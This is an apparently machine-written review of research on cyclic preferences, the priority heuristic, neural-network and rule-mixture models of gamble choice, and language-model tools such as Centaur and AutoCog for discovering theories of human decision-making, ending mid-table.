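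But people with cyclic preferences can pass the test. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x half the time, and has the reverse cycle the other half. Their preferences are never transitive, but they choose each option in each pair 50% of the time, which easily satisfies the condition. Birnbaum (2011) objected in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that if researchers assume each choice is independent of the others, percentages alone can't identify the mixture behind them. He also questioned whether the choices were independent. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* that Birnbaum's tests of independence had unknown error rates and gave inconsistent results for the same person.

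Birnbaum (2010), however, had found that few people's choices between gambles fitted any rule based on a difference threshold. The most common patterns matched Birnbaum's own model, which gives each gamble a value. *Risky decision making* (2016) likewise reports that later studies did not replicate Tversky's result.

### Later evidence on cycles

More recent analyses suggest that a minority of people do cycle when researchers choose gambles to produce cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews four replications of Tversky's gambling experiment. Statistical comparisons gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for just over 20% of participants, and against a mixture of transitive rankings for about a quarter.

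Ranyard and colleagues also compared a difference threshold model with an additive difference model, in which people weigh the gap in probability against the gap in prize. An additive difference model that allowed cycles or other violations fitted significantly better than the difference threshold model for about 20% of all participants. Some people whose choices cycle may therefore be using all the information.

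Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate cycles from mistakes. People usually take longer and make more mistakes on close decisions. If someone chooses x over y more often only because of noise, the choices of x should tend to be slow. They inferred that a person preferred x to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y.

They applied this method to two earlier experiments, the first with 60 people and the second with 30. Among the possible cycles in which the method could establish every preference, an average of 19% were real in the first experiment and 14% in the second. If strong preferences lead to fast choices and noise is unbiased, no transitive preference can explain these cycles, even one that changes from day to day. But they had to estimate each distribution of response times from at most 48 repetitions of a pair,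 so some of the cycles could be due to chance. Both experiments were also designed to study intransitive choice.

The highest rates of intransitive choice come from gambles designed to produce it. Three gambles can be arranged so that the first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used such gambles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. A reanalysis in *Testing Transitivity* estimated that 11% of preference patterns were cycles that favored the gamble likely to pay more in each pair, while about 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. The cycles were statistically significant in four of the 11 sets of three gambles.

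Cycles seem to be less common when the options were not designed to produce them. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets* (2025), 69 of 76 people were transitive in every group of three budgets they compared, whereas someone choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of such groups. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a conference abstract on moral choices, reports that all 28 people tested fitted a single transitive preference with noise. But that model allowed high error rates, and it performed poorly when the researchers tightened the limit. So for most people and most sets of options, cycles are probably too rare to make a value model useless, though such a model would still be wrong about people who consistently use a difference threshold.

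### Is there a common scale of value?

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, object to value models for a more basic reason. They argue that people have no universal scale, such as utility or happiness, for valuing every option. In their view, people compare options only with respect to a particular value that matters at the time, called a covering value.

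Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two job candidates. The first has an h-index, a measure of research impact, of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. The university can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown think there is no further scale of "academic quality" on which 22 points of h-index could outweigh three points of teaching. If the selectors consider only these two candidates, they have to pick one of the two values and decide on that. Trade-offs remain possible within a value. For example, being very outgoing might make up for being slightly less conscientious, if both traits matter for teaching.

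Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that a scale does not exist, but they argue that inconsistent choices are less puzzling without one. If each value can only rank the options, the chooser has to combine rankings. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, for three or more options, any method that always combines the rankings into one consistent ranking, and meets two other mild conditions, must let one of the original rankings overrule the rest. Tallying counts every cue equally and can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Take-the-best avoids cycles by letting the first cue that differs between two options overrule the others.

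Economists' standard reply, which Walasek and Brown themselves describe, is that a utility function need not measure anything in a person's mind, as long as the person chooses as if maximising it. Someone who follows take-the-best never trades one cue against another, but giving the cues weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 still reproduces every choice. A score can therefore be fitted to a person's choices even if they have no common currency.

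The reply works only for consistent choices. If the university decides on research one year and on teaching the next, no fixed score for each candidate can fit both decisions, and the model needs the value that applied as an input. The scores also don't measure how much the person values each option. Someone who uses take-the-best has no reason to think that 1000 is only slightly better than 0111, although the scores are 8 and 7. The experiments with gambles do not settle the dispute, because Walasek and Brown exclude gambles from their argument and focus on everyday choices.

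### Inferring the rule from a perfect fit

When two rules fit the same choices, a researcher can sometimes tell them apart by using different pairs of patients. For example, one person might consider only whether a patient has any dependents, while another might ignore differences of fewer than two dependents.

| Dependents | "Any dependents?" | Ignore gaps under two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 against 0 | counts | counts |
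| 2 against 1 | ignored | ignored |
| 1 against 0 | counts | ignored |
| 3 against 1 | ignored | counts |

Either of the last two pairs can distinguish these people, but the first two can't. The difference matters for the choice of model because a value model can represent the first rule exactly, while the second rule can produce cycles when there are other cues to fall back on.

Other rules choose the same option in every pair, so no new pair can distinguish them. With four yes-or-no cues, for example, a weighted sum with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 always makes the same choice as take-the-best, and so does one with weights 27, 9, 3 and 1. The researcher then needs other evidence, such as response times.

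The adviser's choices raise a similar problem. Another person might really prefer the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, but make a mistake a third of the time. Both people would choose each place over the next two-thirds of the time, and a pairwise model could fit both perfectly. The student could distinguish them by offering all three pairs on the same day. The adviser's three answers would never form a cycle, but the other person's would on a third of days if the mistakes are independent, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

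Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove a more general result. They consider people whose valuation of an option depends on the other options available, and who choose each option with a probability proportional to that valuation. They also assume a form of monotonicity, which implies that improving an option while leaving the others alone never makes it less likely to be chosen. The same probabilities could then come from someone with a fixed value for each option who deliberately randomises. This second person picks the probabilities p that maximise

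Σ v(a) p(a) − C(p)

where v(a) is the value of option a and C is the cost of a given set of probabilities. The result doesn't rescue the Bradley-Terry model, because the analysis treats one set of options at a time and the cost can differ between sets. But it does mean that choice probabilities alone can't separate these two kinds of people. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest adding response times or brain imaging.

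Tversky's own data illustrate the difficulty. Each of his eight participants made 200 choices between the five gambles, and six participants appeared to have cyclic preferences. For four of those six, Ranyard and colleagues found that a model with cycles and a model without them both fitted well.

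## Choosing between gambles: the priority heuristic and neural networks

Tversky's gambles belong to a long line of research on risky choice, in which people choose between options with stated payoffs and probabilities. Most theories in this field are value models, which score each gamble by multiplying and adding. The oldest uses expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Expected utility theory first converts each payoff into its value to the person, or utility, so a second $1,000 can be worth less than the first. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, also converts the probabilities into decision weights and makes a loss count for more than an equal gain.

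### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people make difficult choices between gambles without calculating a score. For gambles with two outcomes and no losses, their rule has three steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
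2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The priority heuristic applies a difference threshold to one cue at a time, with the order and the thresholds fixed in advance. The threshold for comparing minimum gains is one tenth of the maximum gain, which Brandstätter and colleagues assume people round to the nearest "prominent number", such as 100, 200 or 500.

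The table shows two choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article.

| | Smaller prize | Larger prize | Majority choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | Smaller prize (80% of people) |
| Second choice | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | Larger prize (65% of people) |

In the first choice, the minimum gains are 3,000 and 0. A tenth of 4,000 is 400, which rounds to 500. The difference of 3,000 is larger than that, so the heuristic picks the certain 3,000. In the second choice, both minimum gains are 0. The chances of winning nothing are 75% and 80%, only five points apart, so the heuristic compares the maximum gains and picks the gamble offering 4,000. It predicts the majority choice both times.

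Expected utility theory can't explain this reversal. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) is less than 0.20 × u(4,000), so u(3,000) is less than 0.8 × u(4,000). Prospect theory can explain the reversal, because its decision weights can make the step from 80% to certainty count for more than the step from 20% to 25%.

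The heuristic also predicts the cycle in Tversky's gambles, because the chance of winning differs by about four percentage points between neighbouring gambles but by about 17 between gambles a and e.

Brandstätter and colleagues took the order of the steps mostly from earlier research and used an experiment to decide the order of the last two. They gave 41 students four pairs of gambles with the same minimum gain, in which one gamble had the better chance and the other the larger prize. On average, 81% chose the gamble with the better chance, so the researchers put probability second.

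They then tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies, none of them designed for this purpose. It predicted 87% of the majority choices, compared with 77% for cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory that handles gambles with many outcomes. The heuristic had no settings to adjust, while prospect theory used settings estimated from other datasets. When fitted to the same problems, prospect theory matched 87% to 99% of majority choices in the three datasets for which Brandstätter and colleagues report this. The comparison is therefore good evidence that prospect theory's settings transfer poorly between datasets, but weaker evidence that people don't make trade-offs.

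### Evidence against the heuristic

One problem in these tests offered a choice between a 74% chance of winning 88 points and an 86% chance of winning 19. The chances of winning nothing differ by 12 percentage points, so the heuristic picks the second gamble, although the first has four times the expected value. Most people chose the first.

Brandstätter and colleagues examined this weakness with another 450 problems. When the two gambles' expected values were nearly equal, the heuristic predicted at least 16 percentage points more of the majority choices than any rival theory. When one expected value was more than about twice the other, the rival theories did better. In the quarter of problems with the largest ratios, the heuristic was right only slightly more than half the time, and picking the gamble with the higher expected value predicted choices about as well as any theory.

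Michael Birnbaum designed problems on which the heuristic should fail even without such large differences. In one, people chose which urn to draw a marble from:

| | 85 marbles | 10 marbles | 5 marbles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urn A | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Urn B | $100 | $100 | $7 |

The minimum gains differ by $43, far more than the $10 threshold, so the heuristic predicts that people will pick A. But 63% of people picked B. When Birnbaum grouped the marbles that had the same prize, so that A had 15 marbles worth $50 and B had 95 worth $100, only 20% picked B. The heuristic predicts A in both versions, so it can't explain the change.

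Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch argued in 2008 that many problems in the original contest could not distinguish between the theories. They found that the heuristic predicted well where it agreed with cumulative prospect theory, but very poorly where the two disagreed. Their participants' decision times and information search also fitted prospect theory better.

The original article reported response times that supported the heuristic. People took a median of 9.3 seconds to choose between two-outcome gambles when the heuristic required only one step, and 10.1 seconds when it required all three. But a large difference between the minimum gains could also make the choice easier for someone who weighs all the information.

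Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen recorded which information people looked at, using on-screen boxes that opened under the mouse pointer. Someone who follows the priority heuristic should compare one gamble's minimum gain with the other's. Participants instead often moved between a payoff and its probability, as they would if they were combining the two.

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig replied in 2008 that every strategy predicts well on some problems and badly on others, and that people choose a strategy according to how difficult the problem is. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, which they later wrote with Pachur, gives this some support. In one experiment, the priority heuristic predicted the direction of people's search better than a model that weighs and adds. In another, simple rules that do make trade-offs predicted choices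 best when the problems were easy. One such rule averages each gamble's payoffs and ignores the probabilities.

The reply makes the heuristic more plausible but less useful for prediction, because a researcher must also know when people will use it. Birnbaum's urns remain a problem because their expected values are almost equal, so the choice should count as difficult.

### Neural networks with one constraint at a time

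The contests of 2006 involved a few hundred problems, too few to train a large neural network. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. The full collection, choices13k, came from 14,711 online workers in the United States, according to *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests for language models. One of its questions offers a choice between two machines. The first has a 95% chance of paying $26 and otherwise costs the player $1, while the second has a 95% chance of paying $21 and otherwise pays $23.

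Peterson and colleagues turned each theory into a neural network by fixing part of the network's structure and letting it learn the rest. The expected utility version learns a curve u that converts payoffs into utilities, but it must multiply each utility by the stated probability and add the products. The prospect theory version also learns a curve π for the probabilities. A "value-based" network can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but it must score each gamble separately. In all three, a formula like Bradley-Terry converts the scores into a probability of choice. The "context-dependent" network is an unconstrained pairwise model.

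The researchers trained each network on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows the share of problems on which each model predicted the majority choice, as Peterson and colleagues reported it. It also shows the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing a gamble, from a re-run of the same models by Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*.

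| Network | What it computes | Majority choices | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | Sum of u(payoff) × probability | 81.4% | 0.0222 |
| Prospect theory | Sum of u(payoff) × π(probability) | 82.3% | 0.0206 |
| Value-based | Any score for one gamble | not reported | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles | 84.8% | 0.0134 |
| Mixture of theories | Blend of simple theories, set by both gambles | 84.2% | 0.0114 |

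An error of 0.0222 means that predictions are typically off by about 15 percentage points, and 0.0114 means about 11. The differences look smaller in the column for majority choices because most models can predict which gamble is more popular without accurately predicting by how much.

The largest improvement came when Peterson and colleagues dropped the requirement of a separate score for each gamble. That improvement doesn't mean that people's preferences cycled, because a value model can also fit transitive preferences badly. To find out what the unrestricted network had learned, the researchers returned to the prospect theory formula and let its curves change with different information. Letting the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only a little, but including the payoffs in both gambles helped a great deal. Adding the probabilities helped only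 a little more.

When the training data were no larger than in earlier studies, however, theories written by researchers generally predicted better than the networks. Cumulative prospect theory predicted better than the original version on small samples but worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychologists' theories too simple.

### The mixture of theories

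The context-dependent network predicts well but gives little insight into how people choose. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked for problems on which it did much better than expected utility theory. One group of problems had a dominated gamble, meaning that every outcome of the other gamble was better than every outcome of that one. For example, one gamble might pay $11 or $12 and the other $9 or $10. A value model gives these gambles similar scores and so predicts many mistakes, but anyone who compares the payoffs can see that the first is better.

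Their mixture of theories predicts the same learned probability for all dominated gambles. For other problems, it blends two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight. It also blends two probability curves, one that leaves the stated probabilities almost unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Two further networks take both gambles as input and set the weights for blending the curves. For example, if a $10 loss counts as −10 on one utility curve and −20 on the other, weights of 30% and 70% give −17.

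This model predicted choices in new problems about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of the payoffs best predicted which utility curve the model used. But people could make these choices without blending two curves. Peterson and colleagues leave it to future researchers to turn the mixture into a model of the steps people take.

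### How the heuristics compared

Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 other theories of risky choice, and none predicted better than prospect theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a squared error of 0.238 for the priority heuristic on 48 problems where people had received no feedback, compared with 0.020 for a version of cumulative prospect theory that allows for random choice.

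Much of this gap arises because the heuristic gives only yes-or-no answers. On the two choices between 3,000 and 4,000, it predicts that everyone will choose the majority option, when only 80% and 65% did. Its average squared error on these choices is therefore 0.08, even though it gets both majorities right. But a version of cumulative prospect theory that also gives only yes-or-no answers had an overall error of 0.141, still much lower than the heuristic's overall error.

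### BEAST-GB

Plonsky and colleagues organised a competition in 2018, called CPC18, to predict choices between gambles. Teams could train their models on 210 problems and had to predict choices on 60 new ones. Many of the participants' choices came after they had seen the results of earlier ones. The winning model, later named BEAST-GB, combined psychological theory with machine learning in three steps:

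1. Calculate the predictions of BEAST, a psychological model in which people combine expected values with a few imagined outcomes of each gamble. Some of these imagined outcomes are biased, for example by ignoring the stated probabilities.
2. Add 13 features based on the separate psychological mechanisms in BEAST, along with a description of the gambles.
3. Train a gradient boosting algorithm on all of this. The algorithm builds many small decision trees in sequence, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

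Plonsky and colleagues measured success by how many people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th of 20. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which was not statistically significantly different from the winner's score. Removing either BEAST's predictions or the 13 features made the winning model worse.

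On choices13k, Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST alone fell behind their best network as the data grew. But Plonsky and colleagues later reported that BEAST-GB, a flexible model that starts from a psychologist's account of what matters in a choice, predicts better than deep learning models on large datasets too. The published version of their work, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory alone does badly.

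### A mixture of twelve simple rules

Seror replaced the curves of prospect theory with 12 rules that have no adjustable parameters. One rule picks the gamble with the higher minimum payoff, another the one with the higher maximum, and another the one with the higher most likely payoff. Others respond to salient differences, regret or disappointment. Of the last two, one always picks the left gamble and the other always picks the right. A simple formula gives each rule a weight that depends on 12 features of the problem. If a rule can't separate the gambles, the model drops it and rescales the remaining weights.

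Such a mixture can produce the reversal between 3,000 and 4,000 even though none of its rules trades a payoff against a probability. In an invented example, the higher minimum has a weight of 30%, the higher maximum 10%, the higher most likely payoff 10%, and "always left" and "always right" 25% each. The 4,000 gamble is on the left. In the first choice, the minimum rule and "always right" favour the certain 3,000, which therefore gets 30% + 25% = 55%. In the second choice, the minimum and the most likely payoff are both 0 for each gamble, so those two rules drop out and the remaining weights total 60%. The 4,000 gamble now gets (10 + 25) / 60, or 58%.

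On choices13k, Seror's rule mixture had a squared error of 0.0117, almost the same as the mixture of theories. It was also much less able to fit meaningless data. When Seror shuffled the choice rates among the problems and refitted both models, the rule mixture did no better than a constant prediction, while the mixture of theories removed about 80% of the error.

The weights are harder to interpret. "Always left" and "always right" received 54% of the total weight, and without them the error rose to 0.0201, close to that of the prospect theory network. Seror attributes some of this weight to inattentive online workers, but says the two rules may also absorb errors that the others can't explain. A second estimation method reduced the weight of "always left" from 28% to 11% and raised that of the main salience rule from 9% to 23%. So although the model's account of the choices is readable,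 its weights don't reliably measure how often people use each rule.

### Predicting choices in another dataset

Seror also trained the models on choices13k and tested them, without any refitting, on 180 problems from CPC18 and its predecessor.

| Model | Error on choices13k | Error on the other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule mixture | 0.0117 | 0.0148 |
| Context-dependent network | 0.0134 | 0.0173 |
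| Value-based network | 0.0192 | 0.0323 |
| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 | 0.0943 |

The mixture of theories went from best to worst. Its squared error for individual choices was 0.271, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time, so it must have made many confident predictions that were wrong. This suggests that held-out problems from the same experiment are not enough to judge a model. Seror did not include BEAST-GB in this test, but Plonsky and colleagues report that it generalises well across experiments.

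### Readable formulas and language models

Another way to get a readable model is to search for a formula. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a program that tries combinations of mathematical operations and keeps those that best balance accuracy and simplicity. On choices13k, the program rediscovered expected utility theory and, with a longer formula, prospect theory. The second formula predicted 82.4% of majority choices, about the same as the prospect theory network. The best formula calculated each gamble's advantage over the other before comparing them.

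Such a search may not always succeed. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) argue that turning an accurate predictor into an equally accurate readable model can require an impractical amount of computation.

Language models can predict choices and explain them in ordinary words. Some researchers train them on choices from many experiments at once. Centaur, the model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), is an example. Others combine language models with psychological theory. In one method from *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), a language model extracts features from a verbal description of a gamble, based on the psychological model BEAST. A regression then uses those features to predict the choice.

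*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a small language model to reason in words before predicting choices from choices13k. Its explanations included plausible causes, such as risk-seeking and the underweighting of small probabilities. They also included delay discounting (the tendency to value later rewards less) and social norms, which are unlikely reasons for preferring one gamble to the other because the gambles differed only in payoffs and probabilities. A model can therefore explain its prediction in plain English without describing how anyone made the choice.

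### What average choices hide

Most of these models predict the share of a group that chooses each gamble. Suppose 100 people choose between a gamble with a larger prize and one with a better chance of winning. Each person takes the gamble with the better chance only if its chance is higher by at least a certain threshold. The threshold is 5, 10, 15 or 20 percentage points, with 25 people at each level.

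| Difference in the chance of winning | Share choosing the better chance |
| --- | --- |
| 4 points | 0% |
| 7 points | 25% |
| 12 points | 50% |
| 17 points | 75% |
| 22 points | 100% |

Each person follows a strict rule and changes their choice at a single point, but a model fitted to these shares would show the better chance becoming gradually more attractive, as if people were trading it off against the prize. A group of 100 identical people who weigh the chance against the prize and sometimes make mistakes could produce almost the same shares.

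Majority choices can also form a cycle when no individual's choices do, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. A theory that correctly predicts every majority choice in such a cycle would be wrong about at least one of each person's choices.

Seror therefore describes the rule weights as facts about the population. If the weight of the regret rule is lower for complex problems, individuals may be switching rules, or the choices of people who use different rules may be combining differently. Peterson and colleagues trained their mixture of theories on the group, then adapted it to individual participants. Its squared error on the participants' other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. This advantage was much smaller than the one for group averages.

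Even with data on individuals, the evidence that people use simple rules depends on the problems they are given. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether eight such rules could give a compact account of people's choices in three datasets. The evidence was strongest in CPC18, a choice prediction competition whose organisers had chosen problems to produce many known departures from expected utility theory. It was much weaker in the competition's predecessor, although the design was the same. A third dataset, with 70 choices per person, fell between the two.

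## Choosing products from expert ratings: Centaur and an automated theory search

Language models can now write a theory of choice as a short computer program, which researchers can test against people's choices. Several teams have tried this on the same small dataset, from an experiment that Hilbig and Moshagen (2014) reported in *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification*.

### The product task

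The 79 participants judged which of two fictitious products was better. Four experts had each approved or disapproved of each product, and participants knew that the experts' validities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. All the ratings were visible and free. Each participant made 96 choices, 32 from each of three kinds of pair. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Kind of pair | Approve only A | Approve only B | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted-additive |
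| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority with the best expert | first, third | fourth | A | A | A |
| Majority against the best expert | first | second, third | A | B | B |
| Tied count | first | fourth | A | guess | A |

The weighted-additive column weights each expert by validity minus 0.5, which gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A leads by 0.5 in the first row, B by 0.1 in the second and A by 0.3 in the third. People who weigh the ratings should make the most mistakes in the second row, where the lead is smallest, and the fewest in the first.

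Hilbig and Moshagen classified each participant separately. Their main version of the weighted-additive rule required error rates to follow this order and stay below 50%, but did not fix their exact sizes. They penalised each rule according to how many choice patterns it could fit. The weighted-additive rule, mostly in this version, best described 87% of participants, and only three people fitted none of the rules. When Hilbig and Moshagen assumed a constant error rate instead, more than a third fitted none.

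They also simulated people who used a rule that was not on their list, a tally that ignored the best expert. The method wrongly classed 93% of these simulated people as ordinary tallyers. After they added a catch-all model with unrestricted error rates, the method left 99.9% of them unclassified. A catch-all can reveal that a rule is missing from the list, but someone still has to think of the rule.

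### Using Centaur to improve a rule

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used two language models to look for a missing rule. One was Centaur itself, made by training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript gives one person's whole session in order, and they trained the model to predict only the person's responses.

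The researchers left Llama's original weights unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. If a layer originally computed XW from its input X, it now computes

XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two narrow matrices learned from the data and α sets the size of the correction. The new matrices contain only 0.15% as many numbers as the original model.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had held out of training. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models and 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

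For the product task, the researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, to explain participants' choices. One of its explanations was a rule with two steps:

1. Choose the product that more experts approve.
2. If the numbers are equal, follow the best expert.

This rule picks the same product as the weighted-additive rule for all three kinds of pair, so only their predicted error rates can distinguish them. Binz and colleagues compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln L for a model with k adjustable settings that gives the data a probability of L. A lower AIC is better. The two-step rule beat their versions of take-the-best, tallying and the weighted-additive rule, but its AIC of 181.7 was higher than Centaur's 72.5.

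They then looked for the choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the rule had. If Centaur can predict a choice, the choice isn't just noise, so a better rule should be able to predict it too. In all the choices they inspected, the person had picked the product with fewer approvals but the support of a better expert. The researchers therefore replaced the two separate steps with a blend of weights:

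weight = σ × (take-the-best weight) + (1 − σ) × 1

The take-the-best weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and σ differs from person to person. A Bradley-Terry formula turns the weighted sums into probabilities. The table shows the chance of choosing the best expert's product in the three example pairs, if the formula multiplies the difference in sums by 4.

| σ | Majority with the best expert | Majority against the best expert | Tied count |
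| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (tallying) | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 18% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 50% | 94% |
| 1 (take-the-best) | 99% | 73% | 97% |

The blend had only two settings per person, and its AIC of 71.7 was about the same as Centaur's. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics in this task and do not follow a weighted-additive strategy.

The formula doesn't support that contrast, because a blend of two sets of weights is just another set of weights. Their version of the weighted-additive rule was also a weak alternative, because it used the validities themselves as weights, so the best expert counted only 1.5 times as much as the worst. Hilbig and Moshagen's weights reflect how much better than chance each expert is, so the best expert counts four times as much as the worst. These weights give leads of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 in the three example pairs, and the blend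 with σ = 0.65 gives almost the same proportions (1.08, 0.19 and 0.57). Someone who used Hilbig and Moshagen's weights would therefore look like someone who mixed two heuristics.

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) later automated the search for improvements. The language model Qwen3-32B received the current program and the choices that Centaur predicted better than the program did, and rewrote the program five times. The final programs had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best scored 71.7. Many gave extra weight to the best expert, which put them between take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule.

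### Does Centaur model people or only predict them?

A model can predict the next response well without being able to produce a realistic series of responses. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines that pay out 80% and 20% of the time, then swap odds after 50 turns. A model that mostly repeats the player's last choice will usually be right, because players rarely switch. But if the model plays by itself, it will keep choosing the same machine after the swap.

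Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner in this game better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Namazova and colleagues found a similar problem in a game where people explore more when they have more turns left, an effect that Centaur's own play did not show. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same game, but they compared different statistics. In a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting and producing responses.

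Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's responses. They found that Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than those models on some tasks when they removed people's earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks it had predicted especially well. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were removed or replaced with an order to answer J every time. When only the sequence of responses was left, with no text about the task, Centaur beat them on two of the four.

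The result with the false instructions is limited evidence against Centaur, because Centaur was trained to predict people's choices rather than to follow instructions, and the rest of the transcript still showed what people were doing. The result with responses alone is stronger evidence of a shortcut. But Centaur always did better with the original text, so it was using some information about the task. Liu and Ding do not reject the general approach of training language models on human choices.

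In the product task, Centaur could have used a different shortcut, predicting a person's answer from their earlier answer to the same pair. The 96 choices covered only 24 different pairs, so each pair came up about four times. If Centaur used this shortcut, its score would be weaker evidence that it models how people weigh ratings. The blended formula would not be affected, because it fits just as well without using any information about earlier choices.

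### AutoCog's search for theories

In Binz and colleagues' method, the experiment is already over when the search begins. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system called AutoCog that also designs and runs new experiments. The researchers specify the task, the kinds of experiment and program allowed, and two starting theories. Language-model agents, all based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then repeat four steps:

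1. Design: two agents each propose an experiment in which one of the current theories should beat the other, along with a statistic to measure the difference. They choose the number of experts, the validities and the pairs of products. The system simulates both theories and checks that 25 participants should be enough to tell them apart.
2. Data collection: the system runs each experiment online with 25 paid participants.
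3. Comparison: the system simulates people who use each theory, drawing their personal settings at random from a permitted range. An agent compares the simulated results with the real ones and decides which theory needs work.
4. Revision: another agent rewrites the weaker theory or its program, with up to ten rounds of criticism. The system keeps the version that comes closest to the results of all the experiments so far.

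AutoCog doesn't fit the settings to individual participants. A theory has to produce a realistic crowd from the ranges that its program specifies.

### Recovering planted rules

Jagadish and colleagues first ran AutoCog on simulated participants who all used the same known rule, which was take-the-best, tallying or the weighted-additive rule. They started the search from other theories. They scored each theory by simulating it on the 24 pairs from 2014 and calculating the average squared difference between its choice rates and the true rule's.

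Without added noise, the better of the two final theories had an error of 0.0025, compared with 0.066 for the starting theories. The search also worked fairly well with random responses. The average error of the two final theories was 0.011 when coin flips replaced half of the choices, and 0.029 when they replaced three-quarters.

The final theories were less accurate about how the choices were made. A language model rated how closely each theory's mechanism matched the planted rule, on a scale where 1 meant the same rule and 0.5 meant a recognisable variant. The average rating was 0.70 without noise and 0.53 with the most noise.

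Take-the-best was probably described in the training data of AutoCog's language model, so Jagadish and colleagues also planted stranger rules, including repeating the previous response and following the worst expert instead of the best. AutoCog found the exact mechanism for both in at least two of three runs. Choosing against the majority was harder, and the search needed up to 20 cycles to find theories that behaved similarly. When the researchers replaced the agents' experiments with random ones, AutoCog still found take-the-best in all three runs but never found the other two mechanisms. This suggests that well-chosen experiments matter most when the language model would not otherwise propose the rule.

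These tests show that AutoCog can often find the rule when all participants use the same one, but not what it would find if half used take-the-best and half used tallying.

### One exponent, three rules

Jagadish and colleagues then ran AutoCog on real people with yes-or-no ratings, starting from take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule. Over five cycles it ran ten experiments with 250 people. The most accurate theory gave each expert a weight of

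weight = validity^γ

where the exponent γ differs from person to person. The table shows the weights for the four experts in the 2014 study.

| γ | Weights | Majority against the best expert | Equivalent rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | chooses the majority's product | tallying |
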